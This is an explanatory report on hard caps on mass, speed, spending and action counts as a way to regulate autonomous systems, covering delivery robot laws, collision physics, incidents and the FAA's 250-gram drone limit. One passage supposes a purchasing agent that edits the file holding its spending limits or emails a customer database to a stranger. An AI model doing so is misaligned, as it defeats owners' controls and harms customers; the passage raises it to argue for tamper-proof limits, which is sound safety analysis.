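# Hard caps on physical and action capacity as a way to regulate autonomous systems

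## What a cap on capacity is and when it limits harm

Governments use two kinds of rule to regulate systems that act without a person directing each move, such as delivery robots, drones and trading programs. Some rules restrict behavior, such as a rule that a sidewalk robot must not hit people. Others cap capacity, such as a rule that the robot may not weigh more than 80 pounds (36 kg), which limits how badly it can hurt someone if it hits them. Faulty software can cause the robot to break the first rule but not the second, because software can't change the robot's weight.

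The weight rule is a capacity cap, a fixed limit on what a system is able to do, whatever its goals. Such a cap can limit mass, speed, force, spending or number of actions. The no-hitting rule is a conduct rule, which the robot could physically break. Engineers have long capped what machines can do. Companies and legal scholars now want similar caps for AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to act over many steps, with little or no approval of each step. Whether caps can work for AI agents depends in large part on why they sometimes work for a robot on a sidewalk.

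### Caps, conduct rules and thresholds

Idaho has used both caps and conduct rules for delivery robots. *House Bill No. 204* (Idaho Legislature, 2017) defined a "personal delivery device" as an electric machine that carries property on sidewalks and crosswalks, weighs less than 80 pounds without cargo, and has a maximum speed of 10 miles per hour. The state's current statute, *Personal delivery devices* (Idaho Legislature), also requires the robot to yield to pedestrians.

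The 2017 bill also includes a threshold, a value above which extra duties apply. A truck rated above 26,000 pounds counts as a commercial vehicle under the rules on driver's licences and equipment, so the owner of a 30,000-pound truck may use it but takes on more duties. The 80-pound limit for robots in Idaho was a cap, even though it did not ban heavier robots outright. An 81-pound robot fell outside the definition and lost the sidewalk permission that came with it, and the definition included no licence or extra equipment that would restore that permission.

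Other rules limit what a robot is used for and where it can go. Idaho, for example, keeps delivery robots off the highway, except along its edge and at crosswalks, and bans hazardous cargo that would need warning placards. These limits change who is near the robot and what it carries, but not how hard it can hit.

### Removing the hazard instead of guarding against it

Safety engineers call the idea behind caps inherently safe design. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, states the principle as "what you don't have, can't leak". On this view, the best protection against a leak is to keep so little of the dangerous material that a complete leak would hardly matter. Kletz dates the idea's systematic study to the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, where a plant held a large stock of hot, flammable liquid under pressure. After the toxic leak at Bhopal ten years later,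 many companies drastically cut their stocks of hazardous chemicals that were convenient but not essential to store.

Kletz uses fire to show how this differs from ordinary protection. A water spray works only if someone or something turns it on. Fire insulation needs no switch, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can forget to put it back after removing it. If the material does not burn, there is no fire to protect against.

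ISO 12100, a formal standard for machine design, sets the same order of preference. Its Malaysian edition, Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), requires designers to change the machine itself first, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. The standard bases this order on experience, which has shown that even good guards fail and people ignore instructions, while features built into the machine tend to keep working. Those features include limits on the mass or velocity of moving parts, "and hence their kinetic energy". The injury researcher William Haddon arrived at much the same order. According to Travelwest's *Kinetic Energy Management, Haddon’s Matrix, and Road Safety*, his first strategy was to prevent the build-up of energy and his next was to reduce its amount.

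Dennis Hendershot, writing for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) in 2012, points out that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, and that a change which reduces one hazard may increase another. A light robot is therefore safer in some respects, but not necessarily in all.

### How much energy a collision passes on

Kinetic energy, the energy of a moving body, is ½mv² joules, where m is the mass in kilograms and v is the speed in metres per second. Doubling the mass doubles the energy, and doubling the speed quadruples it.

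Not all of this energy goes into the person whom a robot hits, though. Suppose that a robot of mass m₁ runs at speed v into a person of mass m₂ who is standing still and free to move. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, follow the collision up to the instant of greatest compression, when robot and person are moving at the same speed. The collision conserves momentum, so that common speed is m₁v/(m₁ + m₂). Subtracting the energy that the pair still has at this speed from the energy that the robot brought leaves

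½μv², with μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂).

This is the collision energy, the part that squeezes the body. The rest keeps both moving together. Bouncing apart afterwards doesn't change the collision energy, because the squeezing has already peaked.

The quantity μ, which physicists call the reduced mass, is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. With a 75 kg person it stays below 75 kg however heavy the robot gets:

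| Robot mass | Kinetic energy at 2 m/s | Collision energy at 2 m/s | Collision energy at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 20 J | 18 J | 71 J |
| 36 kg (80 lb) | 72 J | 49 J | 195 J |
| 75 kg | 150 J | 75 J | 300 J |
| 250 kg | 500 J | 115 J | 462 J |
| 1,000 kg | 2,000 J | 140 J | 558 J |

Increasing a robot's mass from 250 kg to 1,000 kg quadruples its kinetic energy at a given speed but adds only about a fifth to the collision energy. At 2 m/s, a fast walk, a robot of any mass can transfer at most 150 J. The 80-pound robot exceeds that at 4 m/s. Collision energy depends on the speed at which the robot and person approach each other, so a person running into the robot adds energy that a cap on the robot's speed does not limit.

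Crash tests mostly support this. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, drove industrial robot arms into a simplified model of a dummy's head. A 235 kg robot and a 2,350 kg robot produced nearly the same score on the head-injury measure that car testers use, and speed affected the score far more than mass did. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, used a wheeled mobility robot, and their simulations of head impacts showed that mass made little difference above 20 kg.

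In their physical tests, the robot at 60 kg hit a 15 kg child dummy at 3.1 m/s, with an estimated 32% chance of serious chest injury. With a passenger dummy aboard, the robot weighed 133 kg and the chance rose to 51%. By the formula, the heavier version transfers only about 12% more energy, so a small increase can still matter when a body is close to the limit of what it can withstand. At 1.5 m/s they found no significant risk of serious chest injury.

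All of this assumes that the person can move away. If a robot pins someone against a wall, the person's mass is in effect infinite, μ becomes the full mass of the robot, and all the kinetic energy goes into the body. Haddadin and colleagues simulated this for a head clamped in place and hit at 2 m/s. The force on the upper jaw was 1.2 kilonewtons with a lightweight arm and 23.6 kilonewtons with the 2,350 kg robot. A later paper, *The Role of the Robot Mass and Velocity in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2008), suggests that clamping largely explains why accidents with classical industrial robots are so often fatal. The collision formula also doesn't cover running over a foot, because the weight resting on the foot does the damage, even at very low speed. So for a robot that already weighs as much as a person, the risk of crushing or running over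 someone is a better argument for a weight cap than ordinary bumps are.

### From one event to the total

A limit on the harm from each event limits the total harm only if the number of events is also limited. If each event can do at most h of harm and at most n events can happen, the total harm is at most n × h.

The arithmetic is trivial, and its attraction is that it requires no knowledge of what the system is trying to do. It does need harms that add up, which they do not always do, and it needs four conditions:

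1. Harm depends on the capped quantity.
2. No other route to harm is open.
3. The limit sits where neither the system nor its user can change it.
4. A limit also applies to the number of units and the number of events.

A purchasing program that may spend at most $50 per payment and make at most 20 payments a day can lose its owner at most $1,000 a day. Without the daily count, the same program could spend $4.32 million in a day by making one payment per second. If the count stays but the owner runs 100 copies, each with its own 20-payment limit, the most they can lose in a day is $100,000. A per-action limit such as the $50 ceiling therefore does little to limit total losses without an aggregate limit, which caps the total of many actions.

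The other conditions can also fail. If the program can edit the file that holds its limits, it can remove them. If it can also email the customer database to a stranger, it can do harm without spending any money. $50 spent on a dangerous chemical can do far more than $50 of harm, because the harm depends on what the money buys as well as the amount.

The same problem arises with robots. A collision can knock a person over, and hitting the ground can injure them even if the collision itself did not. Paez-Granados and Billard judged that in 7 of 14 trials the child dummy's fall made a serious head injury more likely than not, and they found a risk of head injury from falls at every speed they tested. A cap on collision energy does not rule out these injuries. It also does not stop a light, slow robot from carrying explosives, which Idaho has to address through its separate ban.

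A weight cap is part of a robot's body, but a speed cap can be set by either the motor or the software. A motor too weak to exceed 10 miles per hour resembles Kletz's material that does not burn, while a strong motor that software limits to 10 miles per hour is closer to the insulation that someone can remove. Standards Malaysia tells designers to consider why users might want to defeat a protective measure, for instance because it slows production. It also warns that programmable systems add new ways to defeat one unless designers restrict access to the safety software. AI agents are entirely software, so for them the condition that a cap be hard to remove needs the most work.

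Even when all four conditions hold, the bound may be too loose to be useful. Zanella and colleagues describe a method called a virtual energy tank, in which a robot's controller draws energy from a software account. In the basic version, the starting balance is the most energy the controller can ever deliver. But it is hard to know in advance how much energy a task needs, and if engineers set a generous starting balance, the limit is formally valid but never prevents the robot from doing anything, including making dangerous motions. A robot that stays within its total energy limit can also release the energy too suddenly, so some designers cap power as well, which is the energy delivered per second. For an agent, the counterpart to a power cap is a rate limit, which caps actions per unit of time.

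### Easy to measure or close to the harm

An inspector can check a cap before the machine goes into use. They can weigh a robot on a scale and measure its top speed on a stretch of pavement without understanding its software, and a software update won't change its weight. Checking that a robot yields to pedestrians is much harder. The inspector would have to test it with children, wheelchairs, crowds and bad light, and could still miss the situation in which it fails.

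Weight is easy to measure, but it is only a proxy for harm. A fixed retirement age for airline pilots is similar, since a birth date is easy to check but the rule excludes some pilots who are fit to fly and allows some who are not. For a robot, kinetic energy tracks injury more closely than weight does, collision energy more closely still, and the pressure on a particular part of the body probably best of all. Each of these is harder to measure than the one before. Aviation regulators faced the same choice of measures and chose weight over energy for the smallest drones.

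Even collision energy can be a misleading measure of harm. Zanella and colleagues note that a needle causes sharp pain, while a foam ball delivering the same energy causes little or none. They also show a problem with how ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, estimates a robot's mass. The collision formula should use the mass that a person would feel on contact, which for a robot arm changes with the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. The specification instead uses half the total moving mass plus the load. This estimate is too high in some poses, so the robot has to move more slowly than safety requires, and too low in others, where the permitted speed may be unsafe. A regulator who wants a crude proxy to be cautious therefore has to set the number for the worst case and accept that many harmless machines will fail the test.

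How strict a cap should be depends partly on what people want the machine to do. Zanella and colleagues observe that a robot that stays switched off meets every limit. Hendershot notes in the AIChE article that the property that makes a material dangerous is often the one that makes it useful, as with gasoline, which has to burn. Weight is similar, since a sturdier robot can carry more and cover rougher ground. The Idaho Legislature has since raised its weight limit from 80 pounds to 550.

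## Sidewalk delivery robots: limits on weight and speed

Idaho's law is one of a group of similar state laws, the first of which Virginia passed in 2017. Each law created a legal category, usually called the "personal delivery device", for small powered machines that carry goods along sidewalks. *U.S. States That Have Legalized Personal Delivery Devices* (Gerald Y., 2020) lists 14 states with such laws by the end of 2020.

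The category benefits companies by keeping their robots out of motor vehicle law. The Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center's *Sharing Spaces with Robots* reports that most states don't count these robots as motor vehicles, since they don't travel mainly on roads. They often need no registration, and the federal safety rules for larger driverless delivery vehicles don't cover them. The category also gives the robot a right to be on the sidewalk. The Code of Virginia gives a robot on a sidewalk "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian".

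The robot gets these rights because it is small and slow, but it can't do everything a pedestrian can. The Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center points out that a small wheeled robot would have trouble pressing the walk button at a crosswalk.

### The limits and the energy they allow

Virginia at first allowed only robots under 50 pounds, according to Gerald Y., and Idaho's first limit was 80 pounds. The Washington State Legislature set limits of 120 pounds and 6 mph. Maryland Statutes' *Operation of Personal Delivery Device* (2022) allows robots to weigh up to 550 pounds but limits them to 7 mph on sidewalks. Pennsylvania has the same weight limit but allows 12 mph. *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, from the state's transportation department (PennDOT), also gives a maximum height of 72 inches.

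The last two columns below apply the collision formula, ½μv², to a person who is standing still and free to move.

| Limits | Kinetic energy | Collision energy, 75 kg adult | Collision energy, 15 kg child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2017: 80 lb, 10 mph | 363 J | 244 J | 106 J |
| Washington: 120 lb, 6 mph | 196 J | 113 J | 42 J |
| Maryland: 550 lb, 7 mph | 1,221 J | 282 J | 69 J |
| Pennsylvania: 550 lb, 12 mph | 3,590 J | 830 J | 204 J |

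For comparison, a 75 kg adult who jogs at 6 mph into another adult of the same weight delivers 135 J. Washington's limits keep a robot below that, while Pennsylvania's allow about six times as much as the jogger delivers. US aviation rules limit drones that fly over people to far lower energies than any of these.

Speed matters more than weight here, above all for children. A 550-pound robot at Maryland's limit transfers less energy to a small child than an 80-pound robot at Idaho's original limit. Still, Maryland's 7 mph is almost exactly the speed at which Paez-Granados and Billard hit their child dummy. By the same formula, one of their two impacts transferred 58 J, with a 32% chance of serious chest injury, and the other 65 J, with a 51% chance. Three of the four rows in the table allow more than that. A delivery robot differs in shape and height from their test robot, so these percentages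 don't apply directly, but it would be hard to argue that the limits rule out serious injury to a small child.

A robot's weight matters more when the person it hits has no room to move. Going from Idaho's 2017 limits to Pennsylvania's multiplies the collision energy by 3.4 for a free-standing adult and by ten for an adult with their back to a wall.

A loaded robot may also be much heavier than the limit, because all four of these states weigh it empty. Without a cap on cargo, a cap on empty weight doesn't limit the mass that can hit someone. The Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center gives typical loads of 20 to 100 pounds. An 80-pound robot with a 100-pound load has 816 J of kinetic energy at 10 mph, more than double the figure in the table.

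### Speed limits that depend on software

The weight limits in these laws are capacity caps, but many of the speed limits are conduct rules. Idaho's 2017 bill capped the robot's top speed, while Virginia's 10 mph and Maryland's 7 mph limits restrict how fast it may go on a sidewalk without limiting how fast it is able to go.

The difference is clearest where a state sets a second, higher limit for roads. The West Virginia Legislature's *Rules for personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* allows a robot to travel at up to 12 mph on a sidewalk and 20 mph on a road. Pennsylvania's road limit is 25 mph. A robot built to reach that speed can also reach it on a sidewalk if its software gets its location wrong. At 550 pounds, it would then have about 15,600 J of kinetic energy, more than four times what it has at the legal 12 mph.

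Local limits have the same weakness. Serve Robotics runs delivery robots in Miami Beach that can reach 11 mph, according to Axios Miami (2025). The city's limit is 8 mph, as the newspaper Miami Today reported, so only software keeps the robots within it.

Since April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has let remotely operated small vehicles use sidewalks under pedestrian rules, provided that they cannot exceed 6 km/h (3.7 mph). They can be at most 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm tall, and must have an emergency stop. The operator must notify the local public safety commission before starting.

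The Japanese law caps size and speed rather than weight. This can work because, by the collision formula, a robot of any weight moving at 6 km/h transfers at most 104 J to a 75 kg adult who can move away, and at most 21 J to a 15 kg child. Both figures are below every row in the table. The formula does not cover crushing or running over someone, for which weight still matters, and the size limit restricts weight only loosely. The low speed limit also makes deliveries take longer. A robot covers two kilometres in 20 minutes at 6 km/h, compared with about seven and a half minutes at 10 mph.

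### How companies shaped the numbers

Public accounts of these laws trace the early limits to a particular product, and none of the limits to an injury threshold. Quartz's *Four US states already legalized delivery robots* reports that Starship Technologies, a maker of sidewalk robots, helped draft the laws in Virginia, Idaho, Wisconsin and Florida. Starship's robot weighed about 45 pounds, and Virginia's first limit was 50. Marble, a competitor that was testing in San Francisco, had a robot that weighed more than 80 pounds, so the new laws excluded it. Starship denied that it had tried to keep competitors out.

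Larger companies then introduced larger robots. Amazon's Scout weighed 100 pounds and carried another 50, according to Gerald Y., and FedEx's Roxo weighed 200 pounds and carried another 100. By the end of 2020, Virginia, North Carolina and Pennsylvania had weight limits of 500 to 550 pounds. Virginia had raised its limit at least tenfold in about three years while leaving its sidewalk speed limit at 10 mph.

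Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians*, drawing on WIRED reporting, names Amazon and FedEx as major backers of bills to legalize delivery robots. Pedestrian advocates, disability advocates and the Teamsters, a union that represents delivery drivers, opposed the bills. Pennsylvania's passed mostly on party lines and became law without the governor's signature. Eric Boerer of the advocacy group Bike Pittsburgh objected that 12 mph is extremely fast for a sidewalk, where people walk at 3 or 4 mph.

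Washington, by contrast, tightened its limits during drafting. The original bill set a 10 mph limit and would have let cities permit robots heavier than 120 pounds. The final definition lowered the limit to 6 mph and dropped the exception. The lower speed reduced the maximum kinetic energy of a 120-pound robot, the heaviest allowed without a city's permission, from 544 J to 196 J. At 10 mph, no weight limit alone could have achieved that reduction without banning most robots in use.

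Some states seem to have copied their text from elsewhere. West Virginia's ban on hazardous cargo for "mobile carriers", robots that follow their owner around, refers to "RSA 259:40". RSA is the usual abbreviation for New Hampshire's statutes, which suggests that the drafters started from a bill written for New Hampshire and didn't adapt every line.

A company that builds a light robot and lobbies for a low weight limit may make pedestrians safer, but a limit chosen for commercial reasons is hard to defend later. If a legislature had set 80 pounds because heavier robots break bones, supporters of 550 pounds would have had to answer that finding. Instead, they mainly had to show that heavier robots were useful. The Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center found state limits ranging from 80 to 1,000 pounds, a spread that is hard to explain by differences in how easily people get hurt. By its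 figures, a moped weighs 200 to 250 pounds, so a robot at Pennsylvania's 550-pound limit weighs more than two mopeds.

Formal standards for driverless carts in factories cover how a cart must slow and stop near a hazard, and how its bumper should stop it if other sensors fail. The Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center found no equivalent design standards in force for sidewalk robots, even though pedestrians, unlike factory staff, get no training on the machines around them.

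### Rules that accompany the caps

Every state that limits weight and speed also imposes other requirements. West Virginia allows a robot to run only while an operator monitors or controls it. In Pennsylvania, PennDOT must approve each company before it starts operating, and the approval lasts a year. For the first 180 days, someone must stay within 30 feet of the robot and keep it in sight. After that, a remote operator can monitor it instead.

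West Virginia and Maryland prohibit delivery robots from carrying cargo that needs a hazard placard. But Virginia lets them carry hazardous materials, including ammunition, as long as the operator follows the federal rules for transporting those materials.

States also require insurance, typically at least $100,000. In Virginia and West Virginia, that sum covers damages from the "combined operations" of all the robots under an operator's control. A company with 1,000 robots therefore has the same minimum as a company with one, and needs only $100 of cover per robot. Operators may buy more, but damages from a single serious head injury could exceed the required minimum.

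The states differ most over what rules cities may add. West Virginia forbids local rules inconsistent with its own, including limits on hours or zones. Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Local regulation* (2020) lets a municipality ban robots from a place where it finds that they would be a hazard, but does not let it otherwise regulate them on sidewalks. A Pennsylvania city that thinks 12 mph is too fast for a narrow sidewalk can therefore ban robots from it but cannot set a lower speed limit. Pittsburgh's mobility director, Karina Ricks, said after the law passed that the city was trying to assert some local control anyway.

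Maryland, by contrast, requires operators to give a county or city 30 days' notice and then follow its rules. A single statewide speed limit is easier for a company with robots in fifty towns to follow than fifty local ones, but local governments know better which sidewalks are only four feet wide.

### Injuries and crashes

The best-documented injury involves one of the light robots that the early laws were written for. On September 22, 2023, a Starship robot hit a 73-year-old parking attendant in the lower leg at Arizona State University and knocked her down. Her lawsuit, reported in July 2026, alleges that the robot crossed in front of her and then reversed without warning as she tried to walk behind it, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026). She claims severe and permanent injuries and accuses Starship of negligence and of putting a defective product on the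 street. She also accuses an unnamed remote operator of either failing to intervene or steering the robot into her.

A police report supports part of these allegations. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* quotes the report's description of an abrupt change of direction. The robot started to drive away, then reversed toward the woman again while she was still on the ground. A Starship employee told the police that he wanted to contact her to offer the company's insurance information and promo codes.

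A 45-pound robot moving at 4 mph would pass only about 26 J to a 75 kg adult, far less than any US limit in the table allows. The actual robot's speed isn't public, but the case illustrates how little energy can knock down an older person. A lower weight limit would not have helped much unless it was low enough to ban the robot.

The OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* lists a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone, along with property damage. The entry is weak evidence because software wrote it, and the explanation for its classification contradicts the summary by describing humanoid robots and stating that no harm has yet occurred.

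Two delivery robots crashed into bus shelters in Chicago in March 2026, hurting nobody but alarming many people. On March 22 a Serve robot drove through the glass of one shelter, and two days later a robot from Coco Robotics, the other company in the city's trial, went through another. In *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), published by the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics lab, Serve's chief executive Ali Kashani said that three sensors had failed at once. Coco's Carl Hansen blamed dim light and a remote operator who had decided to steer the robot through the shelter to get around a post.

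In one of the two crashes, the person assigned to catch the robot's mistakes helped cause the accident. Both companies responded by changing how their robots are operated. Serve updated its software to slow its robots near bus shelters, and Coco gave its operators more training and clearer instructions. Vijay Kumar, the university's dean of engineering, expects more surprises of this kind because sidewalks have situations that developers haven't modelled. For example, clean glass is harder for a robot to see than dirty glass.

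The existing caps did not prevent delivery robots from breaking bus shelter glass in Chicago, even though physical caps are attractive because they don't require anyone to foresee a particular hazard. Coco says in Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* that its robots have a top speed of about 5 mph, which is below every US speed limit in the table. A slow robot can still break a pane, and falling glass can injure someone the robot never touches.

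Nobody appears to publish an injury rate per mile for sidewalk robots. Coco says its robots have covered more than a million miles and that this was their first collision "with a structure like this", which leaves out collisions with people and other objects. Kashani speaks of an "awesome safety record" and argues that each robot delivery replaces a car trip, which could make robots safer overall even if they sometimes hurt people. To test that, a city would need injuries per delivery for both robots and the cars they replace, but the operating rules in Virginia, West Virginia and Maryland do not require companies to report injuries.

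The record so far also provides little evidence about the higher limits. According to the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center, most sidewalk robots weigh less than 100 pounds and travel at 1 to 3.5 mph. A good safety record for these machines would not show that a 550-pound robot is safe at 12 mph.

### Blocked sidewalks and growing fleets

Many complaints about delivery robots involve stationary robots. During a trial at the University of Pittsburgh, a wheelchair user said a Starship robot had trapped her in the street by stopping at the curb cut, the ramp she needed to reach the sidewalk. Pittsburgh City Paper reports that Starship paused the trial and later resumed it. A stationary robot has no kinetic energy, so the speed limit is irrelevant in these cases, and the main benefit of a weight limit is that a bystander might be able to drag an 80-pound robot out of the way.

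Width matters more than weight for this harm. A wheelchair user needs a corridor at least 36 inches wide, according to the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center. Pennsylvania allows robots up to 32 inches wide. On a five-foot sidewalk, a robot that wide leaves only 28 inches even if it keeps to the edge, so a wheelchair can't pass. To leave room for a wheelchair on every five-foot sidewalk, a legislature would have to limit robots to 24 inches wide and require them to keep to one side.

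In Miami Beach, a city memo cited by Miami Today mentions obstructed sidewalks, tripping hazards and visual distractions. Miami New Times reported on videos from Brickell, a dense district of Miami, that show one robot in the way of an ambulance and another that a police officer is trying to get around. In Glendale, California, council members want to know whether robots make sidewalks harder to use in a wheelchair. According to LAist, the council asked its staff to draft one proposal for rules and fees and another for a pause while the city studies the effects.

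All these problems grow with the number of robots. Restaurant Business puts the US total at roughly 2,000, on sidewalks and college campuses, and expects rapid growth. Injuries should rise roughly in proportion to fleet size, even though every robot obeys the same cap. Obstruction may grow faster, because several robots waiting outside one restaurant can block a sidewalk that a single robot would leave passable.

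San Francisco used an aggregate limit early on. Supervisor Norman Yee first proposed to ban the robots from the city's streets, then accepted tests in industrial zones. SFBay's *SF sets fees for sidewalk delivery robot testing* (2018) lists permit extension fees for one, two or three robots, from $555 to $1,465. A company with three robots in an industrial zone could not obstruct people much, but it could not build much of a delivery business either.

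Later rules mostly don't limit fleet size, though some address groups of robots. In Washington State, the City of Auburn's *Definitions* uses the term "train" for two or three robots traveling in the same direction within three feet of each other. Florida cities can't ban the robots or decide how many operate, according to the Miami Herald. San Jose has only 35 robots so far, but its draft rules could allow larger and faster ones in bike lanes, according to San José Spotlight's *San Jose to develop regulations for delivery robots*.

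### Miami-Dade and Chicago

Miami-Dade County tried to address many of these gaps at once with its *Ordinance relating to the operation of personal delivery devices and mobile carriers*, introduced in July 2026. The ordinance proposed speed limits of 10 mph on ordinary sidewalks, 6 mph in crowded areas and 5 mph in crosswalks. Each robot would have needed location-based software to enforce those limits automatically, and would have had to stop if it lost contact with its operator.

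The draft dealt at least as much with obstruction. It would have banned robots from standing idle on a sidewalk for more than ten minutes unless they were making a delivery, and from blocking ramps, fire hydrants or bus stops. Operators would have had to remove a broken robot within six hours and report any injury or property damage within 24 hours. Those reports might have provided some of the missing data on harm. Fines would have been $250 for most first offenses and $500 after that.

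The county could also have limited the number of robots per permit and the number of permits in an area, as long as the limit on robots did not amount to a ban there. Most state laws lack an aggregate limit of this kind. It is unclear whether Florida law would have allowed it. The state lets counties adopt rules for safe operation, but Coral Gables, a city in the same county, understood that it could not control the number of robots.

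The proposal cleared the county's Transportation Committee in October (Miami Today, *Robot food cart rules require delivery slowdown*, 2026). In November, *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (Cabrera, 2026) still described the rules as possible, and the radio station Hits 97.3 (2026) listed November 17 as the expected date of the final vote.

The commissioners then set the plan aside because regulating the robots would have cost more than the fees would bring in, which the county code bars, according to Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026). Unlike a weight limit, conduct rules need enforcement for as long as the robots run, and the county's draft needed people to investigate applications, track incidents and catch idle robots. If the county charged $100 a year per robot, as Miami Beach does, 500 robots would raise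 $50,000, which would hardly pay for one inspector.

Florida counties and cities may lose the power to charge fees for delivery robots. In February, the Florida Legislature (2026) considered an amendment to bar them from charging operating fees while still letting them make safety rules. A county that has to cover its costs from fees could then be unable to pay for regulating the robots.

Chicago instead set an end date for its permission. Its City Council approved a pilot program in 2022, and about 100 robots from Coco and Serve now operate there, according to the GRASP Lab article. The pilot will end in May 2027 unless the Council votes to continue it, whereas Miami-Dade needed a vote to restrict its robots. Chicago has added a category for robot complaints to its 311 service line. Josh Robertson, a resident who started a petition after the pilot began, wants the city to pause the program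 until there has been a public hearing.

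## Small drones: how 250 grams became a legal line

The best-known weight limit for drones, 250 grams, came from an injury calculation short enough to check by hand. None of the weight limits for sidewalk robots seems to have come from such a calculation.

In October 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that hobbyists would have to register their drones. It asked a task force of companies and associations which drones were light enough to exempt. The 25 members included the drone makers DJI and Parrot, the retailers Amazon and Walmart, and an airline pilots' union. They chose a cutoff of 250 grams (0.55 pounds).

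For registration, 250 grams is a threshold, because heavier drones can still fly once their owners have registered. The FAA has since used it to decide which drones may fly over people, although the task force had warned against reusing it for such purposes.

### The calculation

The members met from November 3 to 5. According to the FAA Registration Task Force's *RTF ARC Recommendations Final Report* (2015), they considered speed, kinetic energy, cargo, cameras and the ability to fly autonomously, then chose weight because owners would easily understand it.

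The task force started with a 2012 report from MITRE, a US research organization, which estimated that an object with 80 J of kinetic energy has a 30% chance of killing a person it hits on the head. The task force then calculated how heavy a drone must be to reach 80 J when it falls.

A falling object stops accelerating when the drag of the air equals its weight:

mg = ½ρSC_dV²

Here m is the mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, ρ is the density of air (1.225 kg/m³), S is the area that meets the air, and V is the final speed. C_d is the drag coefficient, which is low for streamlined shapes. The task force assumed an area of 0.02 m², or 10 by 20 cm, and a drag coefficient of 0.3. Solving for V² and putting the result into ½mV² gives the energy on landing:

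E = m²g / (ρSC_d)

The energy rises with the square of the mass because a heavier object of the same size also falls faster. Setting E to 80 J gives a mass of 245 g, which is close to the task force's 250 g. A 250 g drone would hit the ground at about 26 m/s (58 mph) with 83 J of kinetic energy.

The second step estimated how often such a drone would kill someone. The task force multiplied the drone's area by the number of people per square metre, the share of them who are outdoors and exposed, and the chance that a hit is fatal. It then divided by the number of flight hours between failures:

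0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3 / 100 = 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per flight hour

That is one death in about 21 million hours. The calculation assumes a city with 10,000 people per square mile. For comparison, the task force gave an actual rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for general aviation, which is mostly private flying, and an acceptable level of about 10⁻⁹ for airlines. It judged the drone's risk reasonable.

The calculation left out drones hitting other aircraft, including their engines, propellers and rotors, because the task force lacked data on such collisions. Groups representing pilots of crewed aircraft objected. Other members pointed to 25 years of FAA records in which birds averaging four pounds very rarely caused fatal crashes.

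Some members thought the resulting 250 g threshold was so low that it would cover toys and make people take registration less seriously, and noted that other countries used 1 or 2 kg. Other members wanted no exemption at all. Some felt they had not had enough time to check the assumptions.

The FAA Registration Task Force agreed on 250 g as part of a package that included free online registration and a single registration number for all of an owner's drones. It stated that the weight was for "registration purposes only" and that the FAA should not use it to set operating restrictions or categories "unless safety concerns require the FAA to take appropriate action".

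### Which inputs matter

The 250 g figure came entirely from the first step. In the second step, weight affects the result only through the drone's area and the chance that a hit is fatal, which cannot exceed 1. Suppose a 2 kg drone has five times the area of a 250 g drone and kills everyone it hits. The formula gives 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per flight hour, still 64 times lower than the rate for general aviation. If the task force had only wanted drones to be as safe as private planes, it could have chosen 2 kg. Some members asked why drones should have to be safer than that. One answer is that pedestrians hit by drones did not choose to take the risk, unlike most people who die in private planes.

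The other inputs were rough guesses. *Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category* (Stockwell and Schulman, 2016) estimates a plausible range for each. Population density varies by a factor of 10,000 between Wyoming and New York City. The failure rate, the area of impact and the chance of death each vary by a factor of 100, and the share of people exposed varies by a factor of 10. Together, these ranges put the risk between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻² deaths per flight hour. The low end describes an experienced pilot in an empty park, and the high end describes a beginner flying a larger drone over a crowded beach.

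They overstate the case when they conclude that the chance of death from a hit has little effect on the result, since by their own ranges it matters as much as the failure rate. Where someone flies matters far more than either, and a weight limit does not restrict that.

### DJI's case for two kilograms

Stockwell and Schulman worked for DJI, the world's largest drone company, which had sat on the task force and stood to gain from a higher limit. DSIAC's *How 1960s Nuclear-Fallout Math Influences Today’s Drone Regulations* (2017) calls their paper thorough but "self-serving". For example, they quote the task force's warning but omit its exception for safety concerns, which makes the warning sound absolute. However, most of their arguments are easy to check.

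Their simplest objection is that a drag coefficient of 0.3 is too low for a quadcopter. That is roughly the coefficient of a sports car, while a sphere has about 0.5 and a cube about 1. A quadcopter, with four propellers on separate arms, is probably closer to the cube. With a coefficient of 1, a falling 250 g drone lands with 25 J instead of 83 J, and a drone has to weigh about 450 g to reach 80 J. Heavier drones also tend to be larger, which slows them further. An area of 0.03 m² raises that threshold to 550 g.

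They also question how much of the energy reaches the person. A drone is a wide, flexible object that tends to rotate when it hits something, and early research suggested that it might transfer as little as a third of its energy. On that basis, Stockwell and Schulman put the limit at 1.1 kg. The formula above gives about 950 g if the area stays at 0.03 m², so they also seem to have assumed a bigger drone.

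They trace the 30% chance of death back to a 1968 study that estimated how many Americans would die in a nuclear war. MITRE took its curve from a 2010 UK Ministry of Defence report on debris from accidental explosions. That report had taken it from a US explosives safety board, which had used figures from the Range Commanders Council, a body that sets safety standards for US missile ranges. The council's figures came from the 1968 study.

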